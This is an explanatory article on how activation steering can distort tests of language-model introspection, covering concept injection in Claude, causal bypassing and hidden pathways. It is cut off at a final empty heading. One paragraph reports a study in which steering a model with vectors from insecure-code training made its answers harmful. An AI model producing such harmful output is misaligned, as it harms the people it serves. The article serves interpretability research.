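# How Activation Steering Can Distort Tests of Introspection in Language Models

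## Activation steering and the introspection tests that use it

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it or rewording its prompt. While the model runs, a researcher adds a chosen set of numbers to its internal calculations to shift its output towards, for example, flattery or the subject of bread. Since 2025, researchers have also used the technique to study introspection, a model's capacity to report on its own internal states. Conversation alone cannot show whether a model that describes its "thoughts" has any access to them, because its training data is full of people describing theirs. If researchers plant a state in the model, they can at least compare its report with a known right answer.

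Planting the state also changes the model in other ways, and some of these changes can produce the right answer by themselves. Judging these experiments therefore requires knowing what the researcher added, where they added it, and the ways it could lead the model to say "yes" and "bread".

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. A token's activations at a given layer are the numbers in its vector there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each token's running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream is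 the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer is available to every layer after it.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a "key", which later tokens match against, and a "value", the content they copy when the match is good. Earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores their keys and values in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Steering leaves traces in this cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a model only while it processed the opening of a conversation, then switched the steering off and asked their question. Anything the model detected at that point had to come from the cache.

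At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question the handiest quantity is the logit difference, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, so

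logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln [ p(yes) / p(no) ]

Suppose steering moves the difference from −8 to −5. The odds of "yes" rise twentyfold, but the model still answers "no" more than 99 times in 100, so a researcher who only counts answers would miss the change.

Changes can also appear in intermediate layers and fade before the output. The usual tool for finding them is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2. The lens applies the output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there, to show which words would come next. In GPT-2, the early layers often produced nonsense, the middle layers produced a fair guess, and the later layers refined it. According to nostalgebraist, the lens shows some of what the activations hold but misses whatever does not translate into next-word scores.

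### From a word to a vector

Most of the experiments descend from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, work that the AI company Anthropic first posted in 2025. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He did the same for a hundred other words, gondolas and vinegar among them, and subtracted their average:

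v = activations for "bread" − average activations for the other words

The average contains what the prompts have in common, such as the form of the request and the fact that an answer is due, so subtracting it leaves roughly what is particular to bread. Lindsey acknowledges that such a vector may carry other meanings for the model. The recording is also taken at a token where the model is about to start talking about bread, so the vector may well contain a readiness to mention bread along with a representation of bread as a subject.

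Injection is then a single addition, at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream as the model computed it, h′ is what the next layer receives, and α is the injection strength. With α = 2, the model gets twice the difference that the word "bread" made in the recording. The same α can represent quite different strengths in two studies, because vectors differ in length and models differ in scale. Lindsey repeated the addition on every token from just before the test question to the end of the model's reply, so the model writes its answer while the injection it is supposed to report is still influencing it.

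### One trial

In the standard test, the researcher's prompt explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply, "Ok.", is prefilled. The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so ..." He adds the bread vector on injection trials and nothing on control trials.

A "yes" on an injection trial is a true positive, and a "yes" on a control trial is a false positive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) distinguishes two things a true positive can show: detection, which is reporting that something was injected, and identification, which is naming it. For example, a model might be given 100 trials with the concept "bread" injected and 100 without. If it answers "yes" on 40 of the injection trials, names bread in 15 of those replies, and answers "yes" on 2 of the controls, its detection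 rate is 40%, its false positive rate is 2%, and its rate of detecting and identifying together is 15%. The paper also measures naming separately, by writing the start of the model's reply, up to "The thought is about", and letting the model finish it.

A second language model usually grades the replies. Lindsey's grader passed a reply only if it was coherent, claimed detection, named the right concept, and made the claim no later than the first mention of the word. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on about a fifth of trials at the best setting. Studies treat garbled replies differently, which can change the results considerably. Lindsey counted them as failures, while Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, excluded them when calculating detection rates. If strong steering garbles 60 of 100 replies and 20 of the other 40 claim detection, the detection rate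 is 20% if garbled replies count as failures and 50% if they are excluded.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey uses the term "introspective awareness" only when a model's description of its internal state meets four conditions, including accuracy and grounding. A description is accurate if it is true. It is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. For example, if a model calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, its description is accurate but not grounded.

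Internality requires that a model's internal state influence its self-report within the network, without passing through the model's own output. A model that has written three off-topic sentences about bread can infer from the transcript that something is wrong, but so could any other reader.

The last condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define. In Lindsey's example, someone stimulates the neurons that drive a model to produce the word "love", then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is true and has an internal cause, but the model did not recognise the state before the word appeared. Lindsey requires that the model first represent that it has a thought about love, and that its report derive from this representation.

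Lindsey's test therefore depends on whether the model detects a thought, since an impulse to say "bread" would not obviously make it answer "yes". To do that, the model also seems to need to recognize that the impulse is there or that it does not belong. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have demonstrated the metacognitive representation itself.

### Four routes to a correct report

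Suppose an experimenter adds the bread vector to the model's activations, and the model replies that it detects an injected thought about bread. The grader marks this as a success, but several quite different processes could have led to that reply.

The model may detect steering by reading its own odd text. Steering makes bread-related words more likely throughout the reply, so the answer might open with a remark about a warm, crusty feeling before it claims anything. Every later token is then conditioned on that remark, and the model can infer from it that someone has tampered with its processing. A report based on this inference fails internality. Lindsey's rule that the claim must come before the concept word catches the most obvious cases, but odd phrasing can precede the claim without naming the concept. Looking only at the first word of the answer rules out this explanation, because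 the model has not yet written anything under steering.

Or steering may have pushed the answer tokens directly. Layers only add to the residual stream, so part of the injected vector can travel to the top untouched, where the output matrix scores it along with everything else. Write u(yes) and u(no) for the directions in which that matrix reads off the two words. Leaving normalisation aside, the untouched part changes the logit difference by

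α v · (u(yes) − u(no))

and nothing in this expression depends on the question. If the bread vector happens to lean towards "yes", the model will lean towards "yes" about injected thoughts and equally about whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey raises a less direct version as well, in which the disturbance lowers the model's confidence in all its answers and so weakens a firm "no". Naming is easier still. Macar and colleagues see nothing remarkable in a model that produces the word "bread" after someone has added a bread vector near the top of the stack. A report of this kind fails on metacognitive representation, like the "love" sentence.

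A third possibility is that the model detects that its state is abnormal without detecting which concept was injected. The layers after the injection receive activations that the conversation doesn't explain, some component responds to the mismatch, and the model answers "yes". In this case the "yes" does reflect an internal event, but the word "bread" still comes from steering, and with weaker steering the model might have named something else. Lindsey suggests such an anomaly detector as a possible minimal mechanism, but adds that it could not be entirely crude, because what counts as normal depends on the prompt.

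How crude could it be and still score well? Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the state vector passes a threshold. The squared length after injection is

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h · v) + α²‖v‖²

and the last term grows with the square of the strength, whatever v stands for. The rule would catch a strong injection of bread, and it would usually catch a meaningless random vector of the same length too, without monitoring the state in any interesting sense. Singh and colleagues add that when an experiment contains only steered and normal trials, "my state is unusual" and "my activations were altered" are true on exactly the same trials. No accuracy score from such an experiment can show which of the two a model's reports track.

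The tests are meant to detect whether a model registers the injected state itself. In a model that does, some layer above the injection layer would represent that bread is active although nothing in the conversation concerns bread, and both the "yes" and the "bread" would derive from that representation. If a researcher injected a vector for oceans instead, the representation and the report would both change, even if the researcher had blocked the vector's direct effect on the output words. Such a report meets all four criteria, but it can be worded exactly like a report that meets only one or two of them.

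Routes can also combine in a single reply, and a model can detect an injection but fail to name the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that take images as well as text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, claimed detection on 61% of concept injections, 9% of random-vector injections and none of the trials without injection. It named the concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when it was steered under a prompt that did not call for introspection. Whatever led this model to claim detection evidently did little to help it name the concept.

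### Causal bypassing

To show that a model's report is grounded in an internal state, a researcher changes the state and checks whether the report changes too. But the intervention may cause the accurate report by a path that doesn't pass through the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. It can affect experiments that intervene by fine-tuning or prompting as much as those that use steering. Researchers could avoid it if they could alter one state and nothing else, but steering is far less precise than that, so they have to judge whether a bypass is plausible in each case.

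The vector that creates the "bread" state also makes the word "bread" more likely, so steering can produce the correct name without introspection. Morris and Plunkett at first thought that asking a model whether it had received an injection avoided this problem. They reasoned that a vector for an unrelated concept has nothing to do with the idea of an injection, and they saw no way for it to cause a "yes" except through the altered state.

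A commenter on their post found one and explained it with an analogy. Someone bets a playwright $1,000 that he cannot work "aardvark" naturally into his play. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything, so the playwright has the patient say that yes, he sees an aardvark. The playwright chose the "yes" to set up the word, regardless of what the patient experiences. A bread vector might similarly make the model more likely to give a reply in which bread can come up, and in this prompt "Yes, I detect an injected thought" is the obvious lead-in. Morris and Plunkett edited their post to concede that detection might have the same problem.

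Lindsey then changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could now mention bread after a "no" as well. The detection rate was 18% over 50 trials, close to the original figure. This counts against the playwright account, though 50 trials is a small number and the change does not rule out a vector that makes "yes" more likely for some other reason. The same discussion includes a proposal for a harsher test, in which the researcher tells the model that he sometimes injects thoughts about one concept, injects a different one, and asks whether an injection took place. A model that answers "yes" only so that it can mention bread would then have reason to answer "no".

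Whether a report bypasses the state also depends on what we take the report to be about. If an abnormal-state detector produced the "yes", the claim "something is unusual here" is grounded, because it depends on the abnormality it describes. The claim "I am having a thought about bread" may not be grounded, even when both claims are true and appear in the same sentence.

Bypassing is easier to measure when the state is a single number. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activation of one of their own neurons at a given token. On ordinary text, the reports closely followed the true values. When the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the accuracy of reports on late-layer neurons fell to chance, except at the final token. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activation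 from other signals that usually vary with it. Tang and colleagues therefore count a report as faithful only if it follows both natural and overwritten values, and they treat success on overwritten values alone as anomaly detection. Standard concept-injection experiments test only artificially induced states. They include no trials in which the researcher knows that a thought, such as the thought of bread, arose in the ordinary way.

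## How steering disturbs a model's internal states and its text

Concept injection puts a model in a state that no prompt produced. Researchers then treat the model's answer as evidence about how it works without interference. That inference is safe only if the model could have reached a similar state on its own. Interpretability researchers, who study networks by altering their activations, rely on the same assumption, and some have tested it without asking any model to introspect.

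### Leaving the normal range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines three common interventions on models from the Llama family. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between a model's average activations under two conditions. Lindsey also made his concept vectors by taking such a difference. The second intervention replaces an activation vector with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in activation space carry a given variable, then copies the value along those directions from one run of the model into another.

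For every altered vector, Grant and colleagues had a natural vector it was meant to imitate. They compared the two sets using the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one set would have to move to match the other. As a baseline, they measured the same distance between two sets of natural vectors. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three interventions, including mean-difference patching, which reliably produces the intended behavior. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make conclusions drawn with these methods wrong. But they added the mean difference at its natural size, whereas concept injection often multiplies it, which would usually push the state further from natural ones.

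Geometry explains why this happens so easily. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Take one state at the right-hand edge and another at the top edge, and combine the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second. The new point lies r√2 from the center, outside the disc, although each coordinate is within its natural range. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. In real activations the coordinates vary together, so an intervention that changes only some of them breaks the pattern.

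### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An abnormal state need not change anything. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the added vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and the layer's output is the same as if nobody had added v. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, at least for claims about what the layer computes as a whole. They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs and influences the output only under intervention.

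Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Suppose a model's state consists of x and y, and ordinary inputs only ever produce (0,0) and (1,1). A later unit computes

max(0, x − y − 0.5)

In both natural states x − y is 0, so the unit outputs 0. If a researcher starts from (0,0) and sets only x to 1, the state becomes (1,0) and the unit outputs 0.5. If that unit happens to raise the score of "yes", the model will accurately report that someone has altered its state. But the unit has never been active in ordinary use, so the report is no evidence of whether the model normally monitors itself.

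The unit's output also depends on the strength of the intervention. If the researcher adds α to x instead of setting it to 1, the unit outputs max(0, α − 0.5), which is zero up to α = 0.5 and then rises steadily. An otherwise idle unit would therefore produce a detection rate that stays at zero and then climbs, although a real monitoring mechanism could also have a threshold.

A state's distance from the natural states does not alone determine whether the unit responds. Adding 4 to both coordinates of (1,1) gives (5,5), which is more than five times as far from the nearest natural state as (1,0) is. The unit still does not respond, because x − y is still 0.

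In this example, the difference between the two natural states happens to be (1,1), so a mean-difference vector would never activate the unit. In other networks, it can. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs and two classes, A and B, and add the vector from the average B state to the average A state. Both B states now produce the answer A, but one does so only because the vector activates a unit that was inactive on every natural input. When they move the altered state back into the region between natural A states, the unit switches off and the answer no longer changes to A.

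Some effects also appear only in certain contexts. In an extension of the same network, the altered state produces the answer A when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75, and C when it is above that. Without the intervention, the number would have to reach 1 to produce C. Control questions in introspection tests can miss such effects, since a steered model may answer ten unrelated questions normally and still answer the eleventh differently because of the steering. Ruling this out completely would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues call infeasible.

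### Right answers by the wrong route

Researchers already disagreed about how often hidden pathways matter in practice. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching a direction in activation space can succeed through a dormant pathway. The direction they patch combines a part that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching along it carries variation from the first part into the second, so the direction appears to be where the model stores the information. They called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition also covers explanations that researchers would find intuitive and want to keep. They attributed the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues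 trained and evaluated their interventions.

The argument is hard to settle on an ordinary network because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The added units work much like the unit in the two-number example. Each has a threshold slightly above the highest value that any test prompt produces, so the units don't change the models' answers to those prompts. The researchers then intervened on the models' activations to switch an answer, for example from "he" to "she" or from a singular verb to a plural one. Whenever an intervention succeeded, they turned the added units off. If the answer switched back, the intervention had worked by the wrong mechanism.

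Across about 1.4 million interventions, an altered state's distance from nearby natural states was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine. Liu and Chen score each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. Two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to normal states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough for a planted pathway to alter a decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, researchers cannot assume that a weak injection works through the model's own mechanism just because it leaves the activations near their usual values.

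Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, measures effects downstream of the intervention. They first record the range of each later neuron's activation in natural runs that gave the same answer. Then they repeat the altered run, keeping each of these neurons within its recorded range, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. If most of it disappears, the answer depended on activity not found in natural runs.

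This test separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. The test is designed to detect such pathways, so Liu and Chen treat those scores as a sanity check. They also built a pathway that is harder to detect, spread over 128 neurons that each stay within their usual range, so only the combination is abnormal. For this pathway, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving each layer's activity towards similar natural activity before applying the limits raised it to 0.73 to 0.85 in most cases, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B it was still no better than chance.

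The results partly support both sides of the earlier dispute. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways, so a search for an effective direction will readily find a hidden pathway if one exists. They found little sign of such pathways in unmodified models. When they barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range neurons, which fits the view that the real signal extends over more directions than the researchers had excluded. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. Under similar restrictions, about 30% of its successes on the verb task showed the suspicious pattern.

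Mean-difference patching at up to five times the natural size is the closest to concept injection of Liu and Chen's interventions on unmodified models. At most 0.2% of its successes depended on out-of-range neurons. This is fairly reassuring about steering in general, but less so about introspection tests. The same check detected at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used in-range pathways, which are harder to detect, so it would miss most such pathways. It also needs natural runs that end in the same answer. Models often choose between "he" and "she" in natural runs, but a model that never claims an injection on control trials provides no natural "yes, I detect an injected thought" for comparison.

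### From the activations to the text

Changes in the activations also affect what the model writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured both in Qwen3.6-27B. Stronger uniform steering moved the activations further from their unsteered values and made the text less predictable and, according to a judge model, less coherent. Two methods that controlled the shift more closely kept the displacement fairly flat as strength increased.

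Displacement can also build up during a reply. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), repeated additions can push the state away from natural activations in length or direction, and the text then becomes repetitive and less fluent. Restoring the state's original length and limiting how far it moves along the steering direction helped considerably. Lindsey's test is exposed to this problem because he adds the concept vector on every token of the reply.

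Benchmarks for steering therefore have to check that the output is still readable. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts while the models answered ordinary requests. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the request (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

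with a score of zero if any of the three is zero. A reply with full marks for concept and relevance but 1 for fluency gets 1.5. If its fluency is 0, it gets nothing, whereas an ordinary average would still give it 1.33. The researchers included fluency because a model could otherwise score well by producing fragments that touch on the concept and the request but make no sense to a reader.

They tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the requests and measured performance on the other half. Even so, mean-difference steering averaged only 0.24 out of 2, compared with 0.89 for asking for the concept in the prompt. For every steering method, relevance fell steadily as strength rose. In the earlier of the two layers they tested in each model, the presence of the concept first rose with strength and then fell, so very strong steering could fail even to insert the concept.

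Harmful behavior shows a similar rise and fall. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B with vectors that captured how training on insecure code had changed its activations. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose over the lower steering strengths and fell at higher ones, where the output degenerated, so the fall does not mean that the model had become safer.

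Fluency can also stay high until steering becomes strong. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tested this by steering a model towards seven types of question. For five of them, the intended behavior increased at first while fluency stayed high, but fluency fell at large strengths. Claude's output also becomes garbled at high strengths.

Common performance measures can miss the damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous". Coherence collapsed at smaller steering strengths when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the models' free text was incoherent. Perplexity,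 which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, did not reliably show the collapse either.

A steered model that still passes a multiple-choice exam may write nonsense, so passing does not show that its written reports in an introspection test are reliable. A single-word "yes" or "no" is more like a multiple-choice answer than an essay, and it may still carry information at steering strengths that make longer replies useless.

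How much fluency a model loses depends heavily on the method and the target. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. In *VISPA* (2026), steering towards different human values raised perplexity only from 13.98 to 16.05. This suggests mild damage, although Izawa and colleagues' results make perplexity weak evidence of coherence.

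Many introspection studies discard garbled replies or mark them as failures, but fluent replies can be odd too. In one AxBench sample, Wu and colleagues asked a model to explain natural selection while steering it towards positive feelings and enjoyable experiences. The reply began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and then thanked the participants for their energy and enthusiasm, as if reviewing a conference. The judge gave it full marks for fluency. A filter for garbled text would let this reply through, but its content could still reveal that something had gone wrong, both to a human reader and to the model as it generates the next sentence.

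## Anthropic's strength sweeps on Claude

Introspection tests use a model's text as evidence, and strong steering damages that text. Lindsey therefore needed injection strengths at which a Claude model could notice an added concept and still describe it coherently. He tried four strengths on nine models that Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Opus 4.1. Most of his detailed results come from Opus 4.1, which, along with its predecessor, Opus 4, performed best.

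### The sweep and the judge

Lindsey began with demonstrations that he calls cherry-picked, because he chose their prompts and strengths by hand. In one, he computed a vector for all-caps text by recording the model's activations on a prompt that contained such text and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. When he injected this vector, Opus 4.1 reported what appeared to be an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting.

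To measure how often this happens, he switched to a fixed procedure. He took 50 random words, including "dust", "xylophones" and "denim", and made a vector for each with the "Tell me about" prompt. He then tested layers spaced roughly evenly through each model at injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. He ran 50 trials for every combination of model, layer and strength, drawing concepts at random from the list, and sampled 100 tokens of each reply. He injected each vector at the layer where he had recorded it. The sweep therefore cannot show whether a layer does well because it represents concepts clearly or because the layers above it respond to the addition in a useful way.

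Claude Sonnet 4 judged each reply on coherence, a claim of detection, the right concept and the right order. A fluent reply still counts as incoherent if it invents context or if the model denies having thoughts. The ordering rule accepts a claim of detection that comes "prior to, or along with" the concept word. Lindsey tells the judge to accept, for example, "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the word. That sentence makes no claim about an injection, and a model might write it about bread simply because steering had made the word "bread" more likely. The transcripts he prints are more explicit, so this leniency may not have affected many trials.

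Opus 4.1 did best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, where it passed about 20% of trials at strength 2 and did about as well at strength 4. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. Both samples are small. Ten passes in 50 trials are compatible with a true pass rate of about 11% to 33%, and zero false positives in 100 trials are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Picking the best of many layers and strengths also tends to inflate the pass rate. Even so, luck cannot explain the gap between injection and control trials. It also cannot explain the correct names, since the model could have named any of thousands of words.

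### From missed injections to "brain damage"

At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denies detecting anything. Some of these injections may be too weak to notice, but the model also misses some concepts at strengths where it detects others.

At strength 2, successful reports can be quite specific. With "constellations", the model reported an injected thought and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. With "poetry", its reply was more tentative, suggesting that the thought was about language itself, or perhaps poetry, and questioning whether it had detected an injection or was only alert to the possibility of one. Lindsey treats only the detection and the name of the concept as verified. Everything else, including descriptions of how the thought feels, may be embellishment.

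Steering can also influence a reply in which the model denies any injection. Under the "ocean" vector, Opus 4.1 wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Steering can therefore introduce a concept into the reply without making the model claim to detect it. Lindsey counts this reply as a failure, though he allows that a refusal impulse may have masked some real detection.

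At higher strengths, the concept dominates the reply, which Lindsey calls "brain damage". The model detected and named "dust" at strength 2, but at a higher strength it described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" as if it could see one. Under "vegetables", it wrote as if it were human, saying that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Under "poetry", it ignored the question and began, "I find poetry as a living breath". At still higher strengths, the text is often garbled.

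The success rate therefore combines several effects of strength:

success rate = P(coherent) × P(claims detection, if coherent) × P(names the concept in time, if it claims detection)

The success rate peaks at strengths 2 to 4, but detection itself may peak at a different strength, because a trial passes only if the reply is coherent, claims detection and names the concept. As an invented example, suppose that at strength 2 a model gives coherent replies 95% of the time, claims detection in 30% of those, and names the concept in 70% of the claims. It passes 20% of trials. At strength 8, suppose only 20% of its replies are coherent, but it claims detection in 80% of those and again names the concept in 70% of the claims. It now passes 11% of trials, although detection among coherent replies has risen from 30% to 80%.

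The injection layer also affects what the model reports. When Lindsey injected concepts at later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned them without claiming detection, or claimed detection only after mentioning them. In one reply it first denied an injected thought, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. That report is accurate, but it fails the internality criterion because the model could have inferred it from its own sentence. A late injection leaves fewer layers to process the addition before the model chooses a word, which may be why the model still mentions the concept but no longer detects it first.

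### How far the controls reach

The ordering rule excludes replies like the one about amphitheaters. In the clearest successes, the model also has very little of its own text to learn from. Its reply differs from an ordinary denial at the second word, "I notice" instead of "I don't", so it has written only "I" by that point. But the rule doesn't exclude replies in which the vector made "notice" more likely for some unrelated reason.

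Injection might make the model more agreeable in general, or less confident in any answer. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is "no". Half were factual, such as "Do most spiders have six legs?", and half were about the model, such as "Do you get tired?" Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. Its answers also stayed coherent at strength 2, so the control covers a strength that worked well in the main experiment. At high enough strengths it gave neither answer, so the control cannot detect a bias there. Counting answers can also miss a shift towards "yes" that is too small to change the answer, which is why *Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of the effect in open models, compares logits.

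When the prompt also let the model mention the concept after a "no", the detection rate was 18% (nine of 50 trials), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. That wording also does not remove the earlier problem, since a model steered towards bread can still get to the word by saying "yes".

Injecting random vectors tests whether any large enough disturbance makes the model report an injection. Lindsey found that random vectors never led Opus 4.1 to report one until he gave them the same length as a concept vector at strength 8, and then they did so in only 9 of 100 trials. A random vector has no concept for the model to name correctly, so these nine trials can only count as detections, a looser standard than the one behind the 20% figure.

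This result rules out a detector that responds only to the size of the injection. At strength 2, a concept vector worked in about a fifth of trials, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. The random vector had to be four times as long to have any. But the comparison does not show that the model recognized the concept's meaning. Many random directions may barely affect later layers, whereas a concept vector lies along directions the network uses, so it can disturb those layers much more at the same length.

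Results from reversed vectors are harder to interpret. Lindsey subtracted concept vectors instead of adding them, and at strength 4 this worked about as well as ordinary injection. If a vector produced "yes" only by pushing directly on the answer words, reversing it would make "yes" less likely. Finding that the same concepts worked in both directions would therefore be strong evidence against a direct push. A similar overall rate is weaker evidence, because if half the vectors push towards "yes" and half towards "no", reversing all of them still leaves half pushing towards "yes".

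The words that Opus 4.1 named under random and reversed vectors, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", had no obvious pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, but notes that it may still have detected that something was there. If so, detection does not require a recognizable concept, although concept vectors cause it at lower strengths than random vectors do.

In a further comparison at strength 2, Lindsey used 50 words from each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success in every category and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It may detect these more easily, but topic leakage could also account for part of the difference, because an abstract noun like "balance" fits more naturally into a description of one's mental state than "batteries".

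### Asking without explaining the experiment

In the standard prompt, Lindsey tells the model that someone may inject thoughts, which suggests what to look for and how to describe it. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" It answered affirmatively 20% of the time without injection and in 42% of 50 trials with injection at strength 2 in the best layer. Only two of the replies with injection suggested introspection. In one, with "amphitheaters" injected, the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing". In the other, with "memories" injected, it said that something was happening with memory and described different textures of remembering.

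Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the standard prompt makes the model better at detecting injections, and that it may retain some ability without the explanation. Injection also roughly doubled the rate of "yes" answers, almost always without an apparent sign of the concept. The model may have detected that its state was abnormal without identifying what was abnormal, or the injection may have made an already uncertain "no" less likely. The 20 unrelated questions do not help distinguish between these explanations, because the model normally answers them with a "no".

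Lindsey also asked two even more open questions, "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?" Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept as the subject of their thoughts much more often than the other models did. But a model could answer these questions correctly if the injection merely made it more likely to mention the concept, so Lindsey gives these results less weight.

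### Why some models never raise a false alarm

None of the released models claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 control trials. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which start from the same base models but are then trained to minimize refusals. Some of these often claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often named "apple" or "elephant".

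A low false positive rate can therefore reflect a general tendency to answer "no" as well as an ability to distinguish the two kinds of trial. To allow for this, Lindsey subtracted each model's false positive rate from its rate of correct identification. Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest. Among the other models, more capable ones did not reliably do better, but the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had significantly higher rates of correct identification than of false positives.

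Base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, generally had high false positive rates, and none scored above zero after the subtraction. The later training evidently matters, but these comparisons don't show why. It could teach a model to use information about its internal state, or make it answer "no" consistently enough for an injection to stand out.

### An anomaly detector

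Lindsey suggests that an anomaly detector may produce the "yes." The model detects some concepts more easily than others, so he thinks the detector may monitor only certain directions.

A single neuron could monitor one direction. Let h be the current activations, b their normal values in this context, w the direction the neuron responds to, and θ its threshold. Its output could be

max(0, w · (h − b) − θ)

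If a researcher adds αv to an otherwise normal state, h − b equals αv, and the neuron doesn't fire until α(w · v) exceeds θ. A weak injection would have no effect, and the strength needed would vary by concept. A random vector would usually need to be longer, because little of its length would lie along any monitored direction. Another neuron that responds to −w could detect reversed vectors. So this simple design reproduces much of the pattern in the experiment without representing a "thought about dust".

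A real detector would also have to derive b from the prompt. Because models never encounter concept injection in training, Lindsey infers that such a mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues find that models cannot reliably distinguish altered activations from manipulated inputs, and interpret the result as generic anomaly detection.

Lindsey acknowledges that injection creates an artificial situation and may misrepresent what models can do under more natural conditions. It could overstate their abilities by activating a hidden pathway, or understate them by disrupting an ability that the model has without steering. He used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, so the rates may also depend heavily on their wording.

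### Later Claude models

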